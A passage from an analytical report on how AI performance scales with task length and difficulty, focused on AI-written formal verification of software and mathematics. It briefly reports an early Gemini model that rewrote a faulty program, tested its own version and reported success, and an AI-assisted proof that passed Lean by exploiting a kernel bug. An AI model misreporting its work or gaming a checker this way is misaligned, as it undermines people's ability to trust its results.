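Task length mattered surprisingly little. The models' success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also analysed METR's original data and found a slope four times as steep. The table compares the predictions of their curve with those of a curve that has METR's slope and passes through the same point at one hour.

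| Time a person needs | Ordinary text tasks | With METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

On a steep curve, progress comes as what the paper calls a crashing wave. Models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. On a flat curve, progress comes as a rising tide, with success rates improving a little on tasks of every length at once.

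Leading models from 2025 did better than those from 2023 and 2024, and they gained about equally on short and long tasks, which fits the rising tide. This is the most direct evidence that improvement on easy tasks comes with improvement on harder ones, at least when harder means longer. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and only modestly on long ones, so size alone doesn't explain why newer models improved on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training in how to combine the parts of a long task.

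They also tested several possible reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's data, which take only seconds and which models almost always complete, hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Workers may have misjudged how long their tasks take, which would flatten a curve based on their estimates, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Combining many models in one curve doesn't explain it either, because the curves for single models are also flat.

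The remaining possible explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks have definite answers, so one mistake in a long program can fail the whole attempt, whereas a long memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable. On this view, errors don't compound in most office work because most of them don't make the work unacceptable.

But the design of the survey probably flattened the curve as well. Each prompt supplied all the information the model needed, and the models were told to answer in no more than 700 words. An analyst might spend ten hours on a report, eight gathering the figures and two writing. If the prompt contains the figures, the survey records a ten-hour task, but the model does only the two-hour writing part. Models also could not open files, use other software or ask a colleague questions, activities that account for much of the time long tasks take. Mertens and colleagues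 acknowledge that their method excludes these parts of work.

The researchers also kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that an LLM could save at least 10 per cent of the time. This raises the average score by removing tasks that LLMs can't help with. Of the 22 groups of occupations, installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, at 69 per cent, and law had the lowest, at just under 50 per cent. The survey covered only the paperwork of repair, so these rates don't show that LLMs are better at repairing things than at legal work.

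The filter could affect the slope too. In an invented example, 80 of 100 short tasks suit LLMs, as do 40 of 100 long ones. If models complete 65 per cent of the suitable short tasks and 58 per cent of the suitable long ones, the gap is seven percentage points. If the unsuitable tasks count as failures, models complete 52 of the 100 short tasks and 23 of the 100 long ones, a gap of 29 points. The actual filter may not have removed more long tasks than short ones, but the flat curve describes tasks that suit LLMs and cannot simply be extended to all work.

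Mertens and colleagues found that the leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. They calculate that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. That is faster than METR's latest figure, but success falls so slowly with task length that doubling the length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a two-point gain counts as a doubling. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate, and calculate that the failure rate halves every two to three years. If that continued, models would complete 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks acceptably by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

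### Problems chosen because they were hard

Length is only one kind of difficulty. Mathematicians and other experts have also written tests specifically to defeat AI.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and its top level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of the revised set in September 2026, including the last problem that no AI had yet solved.

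Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects and leaves out questions that the leading models of the time could answer. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 per cent with the use of tools. Part of the gain therefore comes from looking things up and running code, but a person answering such questions at work would do the same.

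Models at the time failed nearly all the problems in both tests, so the tests are a good way to tell a plateau from a delay. The share solved then rose quickly on both. The models that were mastering easy mathematics went on to master very hard mathematics, with no sign of a stall.

Unlike a test question, though, a research problem has no known answer. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 that certain solutions of an equation all lie on a single line, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it with the methods they knew because it needed new ideas.

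One famous success, however, is weak evidence of the success rate. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is more useful because the number of attempts is known. It consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems.

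That is a little over 9 per cent, and the share of complete solutions must be lower, because the 372 include partial progress. The problems it solved were probably among the easier ones, since many experts have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while few people have worked on others. But most of the attempts consisted of a single prompt, and a mathematician who made progress on one open problem in eleven, at one sitting each, would be exceptionally productive.

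The roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress would be an excellent test of whether its successors plateau in mathematics, because the set is large and the model is powerful.

### When nobody can mark the answer

All these mathematical results are difficult, but other people, and often computers, can check them. According to the Xena Project's count in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of OpenAI's papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which shows that the model makes mistakes and that mathematicians can find them quickly.

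Choosing which research to do is different, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to pick the one in each pair that experts had judged better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers and 50 per cent for chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two scored close to 50 per cent and one scored below it.

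With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The best model may have been barely better than chance, and the newer ones may not really have got worse. The gap between 60 and 77 is too large to be luck alone, unless the estimate for people is badly off. People match the experts only 77 per cent of the time, which also shows how much disagreement there is about what makes a good proposal.

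In the same field, AI agents could do better than experts at finding a method when they had a score to aim at, even though models were much worse than people at judging which project was worth starting. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each kind of behaviour had a score, so the agents could try something, measure the result and try again.

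METR's November report gives similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, models failed to design useful tests of AI systems and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reading two proposals or marking an argument takes a person much less time than solving a FrontierMath problem, and most people would call it easier.

| Task | How hard for a person | How people check the result | AI results |
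|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Easy | Calculator | 4% in 2023, trivial now with code |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard | Known answers | About 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
| Text tasks from ordinary jobs, about 1.5 hours | Moderate | An experienced worker reads the answer | 60% to over 70% in 15 months |
| Choosing between research proposals | Quick, but needs judgement | Expert opinion | 60% at best, and about 50% for newer models |

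Across these four, how easy a task is to check predicts recent progress much better than how easy it is for a person to do. We would expect this from the essay on verifier's law, because developers can generate millions of scored attempts at a mathematics problem but not at a choice of research project.

Ease of checking doesn't perfectly predict where models will improve. Models have improved steadily at ordinary office tasks, which have no automatic check, perhaps because an experienced reader can judge a memo in a few minutes and developers can train on such judgements. An easy check doesn't guarantee success either, since OpenAI's model failed to solve the 3,600 problems even though mathematicians could have checked a correct proof of any of them.

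The tasks at the bottom of the table also call for caution because, without a reliable score, progress is hard to detect and the tasks are hard to train on. Researchers would need experts to judge around 800 pairs of proposals to distinguish a model that agrees with the experts 55 per cent of the time from one that guesses.

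## How much of the work of proving software correct can AI now do?

If LLMs improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, they should have become very good at formal verification, because a proof assistant checks every step. In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring verification into mainstream software engineering. He expected LLMs to make proofs easy to produce and the proof assistant to reject any invalid ones. He also expected more demand for proofs, because people have more code to review as AI writes more of it, and he would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct. Programmers could then ignore the code, as they ignore the machine instructions a compiler produces. He suspected that the last obstacle would be cultural, since programmers would need time to realise that proofs had become practical.

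LLMs could already do part of the work. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post by the verification company Galois, found that an early version of the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed a person as its "project manager". Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof in Rocq that any transaction a blockchain system accepts can pay its fees. People spent four person-weeks on the proof in July 2025, working by hand because agents at the time were not good enough. Since then, researchers have tested LLMs on steadily larger pieces of software.

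### Single functions

The first tests used programs that fit on a page or two. DafnyBench, published in 2024, contains over 750 programs in the verification language Dafny. It removes the hints that programmers had written, such as loop invariants, and LLMs have to restore them. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs. By September 2025 the best score was 96 per cent, according to *A benchmark for vericoding*.

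That paper also tested models on harder tasks, in which they had to write both the program and the proof from a specification alone. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a similar tool for the programming language Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model must write more of the proof itself.

VERINA, a set of 189 tasks in Lean, shows the change most clearly. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* collects the published scores for writing proofs for these tasks and adds the score of a new system, EasyProver.

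| System | VERINA tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Best model in the original 2025 paper, one attempt | 4.9% proved |
| General LLMs, 128 attempts | 10.6–19.6% proved |
| A system that splits each goal into smaller ones | 68.8% proved |
| Harmonic's prover, 2025 | 84.7% proved, 96.8% resolved |
| EasyProver, October 2026, one attempt | 100% resolved |

A system "resolves" a task if it proves or disproves the statement. Harmonic's prover disproved 23 of the 189 statements, so a system that could only prove statements could have resolved at most 88 per cent. The rise from 4.9 to 100 per cent therefore slightly overstates the improvement.

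EasyProver uses an ordinary Claude model with no extra training. When a statement is hard to prove, the model can start copies of itself to work on parts of the problem. Each copy starts fresh, may try dozens of approaches, and returns only what worked, such as a finished lemma (a smaller result that the main proof relies on), so the copy that assigned the work doesn't have to read the failed attempts. The hardest proofs took more than 300 copies. At the end, a separate program checks that the proof is complete and that the model has not altered the statement it was asked to prove.

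EasyProver did almost as well on NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial software. A verification condition is a logical statement that a tool generates from a program and its specification. If all of a program's conditions are true, the program meets the specification. For Hoare's instruction that adds 1 to x, the condition would be "if x ≥ 0, then x + 1 ≥ 1". Conditions from real software are much longer. In tests by the benchmark's makers, the best specialised prover proved 3 per cent of the conditions in eight attempts. EasyProver proved 588 and disproved nine, which left three unresolved.

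Some of that jump probably comes from computing power, since hundreds of cooperating copies can search much further than eight separate attempts. The researchers didn't test the same model without EasyProver's arrangement of copies, so it's unclear how much of the jump came from the arrangement and how much from a better model. Either way, AI can now do nearly all of a set of tasks, almost none of which it could do before.

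EasyProver did less well on CLEVER, another set of Lean tasks, where it resolved 113 (79 per cent) of the 143 tasks that worked with its version of Lean.

### Code as programmers write it

The sorting proof at the start of this report was short partly because it ignored how computers work. Its numbers could be any size, and inserting a number produced a new list without changing the old one. Programs in ordinary languages are messier, so the EasyProver team built a second test set, AEGIS, from realistic code. An AI agent wrote solutions in Rust to problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. A tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the translated programs to be proved. The test set contains 2,045 programs and 11,533 statements.

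The translation brings in three difficulties that a textbook proof avoids.

- **Machine integers.** A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space. An 8-bit number can be at most 255, so a program that averages 200 and 100 by adding them first will fail at 300, although the answer, 150, would fit. The prover has to show that no such failure can happen at any step.
- **Loops.** Each loop needs an invariant, and a loop inside another loop needs one that fits the outer loop's invariant as well.
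- **Mutation.** Programs often overwrite data instead of making a new copy. After each change to a list, the prover must establish what the list now contains, or at least that it is still the same length, because later steps will look up positions in it.

One of the programs sorts the numbers in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. The proof only has to show that the program always finishes without failing and that its output is as long as its input, not that the output is in the right order. But the program contains six loops, and the prover still has to follow the list through all the sorting to show that every position the program looks up exists. EasyProver's file for this proof is 336 lines long, for 67 lines of Rust.

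With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000, or 52.7 per cent. It proved 66.7 per cent of the statements about problems that LeetCode rates easy, and 37.6 per cent of those about hard ones. In one case, it could not show that a merge sort, a standard textbook program, always finishes without failing. The program had eight loops whose positions depend on each other.

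The score of 52.7 per cent on AEGIS does not show that the easy progress is over. The researchers built AEGIS because their system had nearly exhausted the older tests, so they were looking for tasks it would often fail. First scores on two other tests, VERINA and NTP4VC, were only 4.9 and 3 per cent, and both rose within two years. To detect a plateau, researchers would need to test AI repeatedly on the same statements. They would also need to allow more than 30 minutes and check how many of the 943 unresolved statements are false, since an AI agent wrote them.

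### Gaps in other people's proofs

Practice problems are still small, even when they use realistic integers. In December 2025 Chenyuan Yang and colleagues tested LLMs on VeruSAGE, a set of 849 proofs from eight systems written in Rust and verified by experts. In each task, the model must write one missing proof, given the code and definitions it depends on. The best combination of model and tools completed over 80 per cent of the tasks. It also completed over 90 per cent of a further set that the experts had not yet finished. This second result is better evidence, because the model could not have memorised those proofs from the experts' published work.

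LLMs have done less well on seL4, the kernel whose original proof took 20 person-years. In early 2026 a model called AutoReal proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, up from 27 per cent in earlier attempts. AutoReal has about seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so its score is a poor guide to what the best systems could do. Proving half the theorems would probably save less than half the labour, since the remaining proofs are likely the longest.

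Both tests also give the model a large advantage, because experts have already found the important invariants, chosen the lemmas and put them in an order that works. The model fills a gap in someone else's plan, much as Claude Code did for its human project manager. To find out whether AI can also replace the project manager, researchers have to test it without a plan.

### Whole projects

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vero*, released in August. They converted 43 software projects into Lean, 30 from Python libraries and 13 from earlier verification projects, and reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand. One specification for a bank's ledger, for example, requires that a new account have a balance of zero. An agent gets 90 minutes to write the code for an entire project and prove that it meets every specification. In a version of the test that looks easier, the agent gets finished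 code and writes only the proofs.

| Agent | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

Ten projects defeated every agent in both versions.

The best agent did slightly better when it also had to write the code, which let it choose code that was easy to reason about. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, but only 201 when they had to use the original code. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient, which might matter to a customer.

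The best agent proved 87.3 per cent of the individual specifications but finished only 63 per cent of the projects. Its failures must have been concentrated in some projects. An average project has about 63 specifications, and if each had an independent 87.3 per cent chance of being proved, the agent would finish a project of that size about once in 5,000 tries. Of the 16 projects it left unfinished, only six were within five specifications of completion, and nine had more than ten left.

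Ye and colleagues think the agents failed because they tried to prove specifications one at a time. Suppose a ledger has ten operations, such as deposits and transfers, and many of its specifications depend on the fact that no operation changes an account it doesn't mention. A good human prover would prove this once as a lemma and reuse it. An agent that handles each specification separately has to rediscover the fact every time, and may never notice that the difficult specifications all need the same lemma.

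Their evidence for this is fairly strong:

- In successful runs, helper lemmas made up over 70 per cent of the lines of proof, and 80 of the 82 successful runs used at least one lemma for two or more specifications.
- Agents proved about 84 per cent of the specifications that needed no helper lemma, but only about 51 per cent of those that needed a chain of four or more, each resting on the one before.
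- When a proof got stuck, agents kept working on the proof and seldom went back to simplify the code.

These findings support the concern De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised in 1979 that verifying a large program takes more than adding up many small verifications, since a model can be good at nearly every small proof and still fail to verify the whole program. The findings don't prove that a lack of shared lemmas causes the failures, because projects that need long chains of lemmas may also be harder in other ways.

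This may not last. A longer test would probably have raised the Claude models' scores, because they were still writing proofs when their time ran out. Time was not the main problem for the best agent, which completed 25 of its 27 projects in the first 45 minutes. But GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and EasyProver's copies already hand each other finished lemmas, which the agents in Vero seldom organised well. EasyProver's published results don't include Vero, though. If newer systems still fail on the same ten projects after a few more rounds, the sceptic will have good evidence of a plateau.

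Vero also contains almost no concurrent software, in which several parts of a program run at the same time. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. Operating systems and databases depend heavily on concurrency, so high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI can verify such systems.

### From a crash test to a theorem

In the largest project so far, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries in October 2026. A library is a collection of code that other programs use, for example to read images or compressed files. Libraries attract hackers because a single flaw in one can expose every program that relies on it.

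Verifying a library normally begins with writing a specification, and the libraries didn't have any. But they did have fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and records any that make it crash. Google runs a free service called OSS-Fuzz that does this continuously for open-source software. The project turned the tests into theorems in roughly four steps:

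1. Take an existing fuzz test, which is a small program that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to the library, say as an XML document to read.
2. Replace "try many inputs" with "for every input". The theorem then states that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check.
3. Compile the program for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, and describe in Rocq how each RISC-V instruction changes the processor and its memory.
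4. Have Claude prove that no input of the permitted size can lead the instructions to a crash.

The theorem covers every input up to tens of millions of bytes long, far more than testing could cover. A machine that tried 10,000 inputs a second for ten years would not get through all the six-byte inputs.

Proving things about the compiled instructions, instead of the C code that people wrote, can also catch bugs that the compiler introduces into a correct program. A proof about the original code would miss them. But working with compiled instructions involves a lot of tedious detail. To show that an instruction may safely read from memory, Claude has to prove that the address is inside a region the program owns, and that can depend on calculations thousands of instructions earlier.

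According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), 239 tests became theorems, an average of about two per library. A typical compiled program had 18,000 instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs totaled about 180 million lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion, but 239 proofs of the typical size would come to only 143 million, so the lower figure is much more plausible.

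The attempt to prove the theorems also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. If some input can push an address out of bounds, the proof fails at the instruction that uses the address, which shows where the problem is. One of the bugs, in the common XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, which makes a program write beyond the memory set aside for its data. Claude also prepared fixes.

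The theorems are narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. They cover only the parts of each library that the chosen tests use, and only inputs under 64 MB. They also guarantee only that the program doesn't crash, so a library that misread every XML document without crashing would satisfy them.

OpenNET reports that Claude went further in one case, proving that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. To follow the standard, the code must produce correct results as well as avoid crashing. But most libraries have no comparably precise standard to prove their code against.

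Another limit is that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the standard C library from the one in the proofs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that even a simple function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version, which the developers had optimised heavily for speed. A plain C program also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 before its own code begins.

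Yet between mid-September and the end of October, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced a proof about a complete x86 program. The program was small and ran one step at a time, the proof assumed a particular model of processor, and human experts guided the AI. It was therefore a much smaller achievement than the RISC-V project, but it suggests that more work can overcome the difficulty of the harder processor.

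### Proving more than the absence of crashes

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in November, was more ambitious. It used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One of these is forward secrecy: an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read older messages. Cryptographers had already proved such properties for the designs of various protocols. The new proofs connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used app, compiled for ARM processors of the kind found in phones.

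The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that a reader has to trust or check. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked by themselves. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover only a test program for one-to-one conversations and leave out other parts of libsignal, such as group chats.

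The proof of forward secrecy is a better answer to Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus than the crash proofs are. A sceptic could dismiss proving that code never crashes as the easy part of verification, repeated 239 times. Forward secrecy is a subtle property that involves the whole exchange of messages, an attacker's possible actions and some difficult mathematics, and the agents proved that real code has it.

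### What a proof costs

The seL4 team wrote 45 lines of proof per person-day, by the figures in an earlier section. At that speed, 180 million lines would take about 18,000 person-years. AI-written proofs are probably wordier than human ones, and proofs about machine instructions need more detail than proofs about C. But even if people could have done the same job in a hundredth of the lines, it would have taken them about 180 person-years.

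We can estimate the order of magnitude of what Claude's work cost if we assume that a line of proof takes 15 tokens and a million tokens of output cost $25 (both invented figures). The main uncertainty is how much the model writes and throws away for each line it keeps.

| Tokens written for each token kept | Cost of one proof of 600,000 lines | Cost of all 180 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $225 | $67,500 |
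| 10 | $2,250 | $675,000 |
| 100 | $22,500 | $6.75 million |

At a hypothetical salary of $200,000 a year, seL4's 20 person-years would cost $4 million. Even in the bottom row, one of Claude's proofs costs less than 1 per cent of that.

The comparison makes Claude look better than it should, for several reasons. Showing that a program doesn't crash is much easier than showing that it does everything it should, which is what the seL4 team proved. The table also leaves out the text the model has to read and the work people did. Anthropic's report has fifteen authors, including verification specialists such as Nickolai Zeldovich and Jason Gross, and their salaries may have been a large part of the cost. But all 239 proofs use much of what they built, such as the description of the processor, and more proofs could use it too. The next proof should therefore cost well below the average so far.

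Category Labs offers a more modest comparison. Its staff guess that agents could now do over 95 per cent of the fee proof that took them four weeks, which would reduce the human work to a day or less. They know the proof well, but this is an opinion rather than a measurement.

### Is the hard remainder shrinking?

On the tests that researchers have repeated with newer systems, early success on easy proofs did predict success on harder ones. DafnyBench, VERINA and NTP4VC all began with many or nearly all of their tasks unsolved, and systems now score close to the maximum on all three. If early success were no guide to later results, at least one of these scores should have stayed well below the top. AEGIS and Vero may still turn out differently, since each has only one round of results.

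Size remains a partial obstacle. AI has written far more lines of proof than people have, but mostly by proving many separate theorems about programs of moderate size. Eighteen thousand instructions correspond to perhaps a few thousand lines of C, which is less than seL4 and about a ten-thousandth of the Linux kernel. Vero suggests that size becomes a problem when the parts of a program depend heavily on each other, because the agent then has to organise the proof as well as write it. In 2025 the project manager organised the proof, and on hard projects still does some of that work.

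Kleppmann was right that proofs would become much cheaper, but it is too early to judge his forecast of full automation within a few years. It is more doubtful that verification has become mainstream. Keles thinks it has, and points to new companies and to the heads of several AI coding tools who now discuss it in public. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. With a couple of short prompts, he had a model describe one of Anthropic's own programs in Lean, and got 16 sets of corrections for bugs. But people who build AI tools or sell verification are the most likely to adopt it early, so these examples don't show that programmers at ordinary banks or hospitals are asking for proofs.

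## What remains hard when proofs become cheap?

Few sceptics still argue that AI cannot write the proofs. Their strongest claim now is that the main difficulty has become choosing the right statement to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, argue that the bottleneck is now the specification and the mathematical model of the program, because no proof assistant can check whether either is right.

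Some of this shift is arithmetic. For seL4, design and specification took about a tenth of the total work. If AI cut the work of the proof by 99 per cent, design and specification would make up 92 per cent of what was left, even though they were no harder than before, and the whole project would take about a ninth of the time. The sceptic therefore needs to show more than a change in proportions. They need to show either that AI cannot help with design and specification, or that programs with valid proofs are often faulty.

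A program with a valid proof can still go wrong in four ways:

- The specification doesn't match what people want.
- The proof connects the specification to a model of the program, and the model doesn't match the code.
- The machine that runs the program behaves differently from the model.
- The proof checker accepts an invalid proof.

### What people want and what they specify

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. The prover confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had generated, yet the agents' version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers, failed when it exchanged messages with a standard implementation. The two computers in an SSH connection compute their keys by combining the same four items in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The opening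 exchange didn't depend on that order, so it succeeded, but the first encrypted message came out wrong. The agents had proved that the program would not crash, but nobody had specified the order of the items.

A specification can also misstate the property it covers. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers who asked an LLM to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The LLM made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic an impossible assumption implies anything, so the false claim became provable.

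Hillel Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, argues in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that people often don't know what they want the specification to be. For example, "all messages are logged" leaves open whether it includes messages that never reach the system, whether the system may log a message twice, and what should happen if the server fails halfway through. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, adds that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better programming language can't settle it.

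Mathematicians have the same problem with AI-written proofs. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them:

- Does the Lean code state what people claim it states?
- Does it compile?
- Does the proof use only the stated axioms?
- Does a second kernel accept it?

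Buzzard shows how easily an expert-looking statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the obvious translation is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, because a working checker will reject every attempted proof of the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Long definitions are also hard to check. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, relies on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

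Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes machine-checked results, applied the four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. This is only one small site, but it shows that readers can be misled even when every checker works correctly.

### The program and its model

Unless programmers write the software in the proof assistant's own language, someone has to translate it. An LLM can do this quickly but may get it wrong. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a database that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent across several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the Raft paper's appendix. This model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In a model of ZooKeeper, a similar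 system, the machines kept old votes that the real program overwrites. The models written by leading LLMs scored nearly 100 per cent for syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code.

*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes a simpler case, in which an early version of Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported success.

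This kind of mistake has good remedies. A conventional translation tool follows fixed rules, so correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it, whereas someone has to find an LLM's mistakes one by one. Programmers can also run the translation and the original program on the same random inputs and compare the results. Proofs about compiled instructions, such as Anthropic's, avoid translating the source code. Keles regards that as a real improvement but a small part of the solution, because people must still trust long descriptions of the processor and the operating system.

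### The model and the machine

Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the kirancodes blog, describes an attack on the library by a Claude agent that had not been told the code was verified. After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

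The runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory to store *n* bytes. A 64-bit computer can't represent a number larger than 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if *n* has that value, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. Lean's proofs assume that the runtime works, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed the fault. Claude also crashed the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, but nobody had proved anything about that part.

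Hardware can break a proof's assumptions as well. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. An encryption program can compute the right answer and still reveal its key through how long it takes to run. Philipp's agents tested for such timing leaks separately because their proofs didn't cover them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a broader version of this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He mainly opposes proposals to prove AI systems safe. In his view, such a proof only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the proof's model of the world is accurate. One proposal would require a proof that the DNA made by synthesis machines is harmless to people, but biologists don't know enough to write a specification of harmless DNA.

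This argument is strong for biology but much weaker for compression. The part of the world that matters to a compression library is mostly its input and output bytes, which people can describe precisely. The runtime bug was real, but it was a single fault in shared code, and fixing it protects every program that uses that code. Hatfield-Dodds himself wants verification used alongside other methods, including tests that run the actual program.

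### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean accepted a proof of something false. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that had no visible gaps and passed Lean's kernel.

De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define new types of data, and one type can contain another that takes parameters, as "list of numbers" takes "numbers". To process such a nested type, the kernel built a temporary replacement for it. If none of the type's contents mentioned a parameter, that parameter disappeared from the replacement before the kernel had checked it. A proof could therefore hide an invalid expression in that parameter and use it to derive a contradiction,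 from which any statement follows. Lean's normal input process would have caught the expression, but a program could send the definition straight to the kernel.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it. An hour later, Lean's developers had a fix that made the kernel check the missing parameters, and they released a corrected version the same day.

An older version of nanoda, a second, independently written checker, had also accepted the false proof. It didn't have the same bug, but a different one made it accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes that the proof could even get past comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs from untrusted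 sources.

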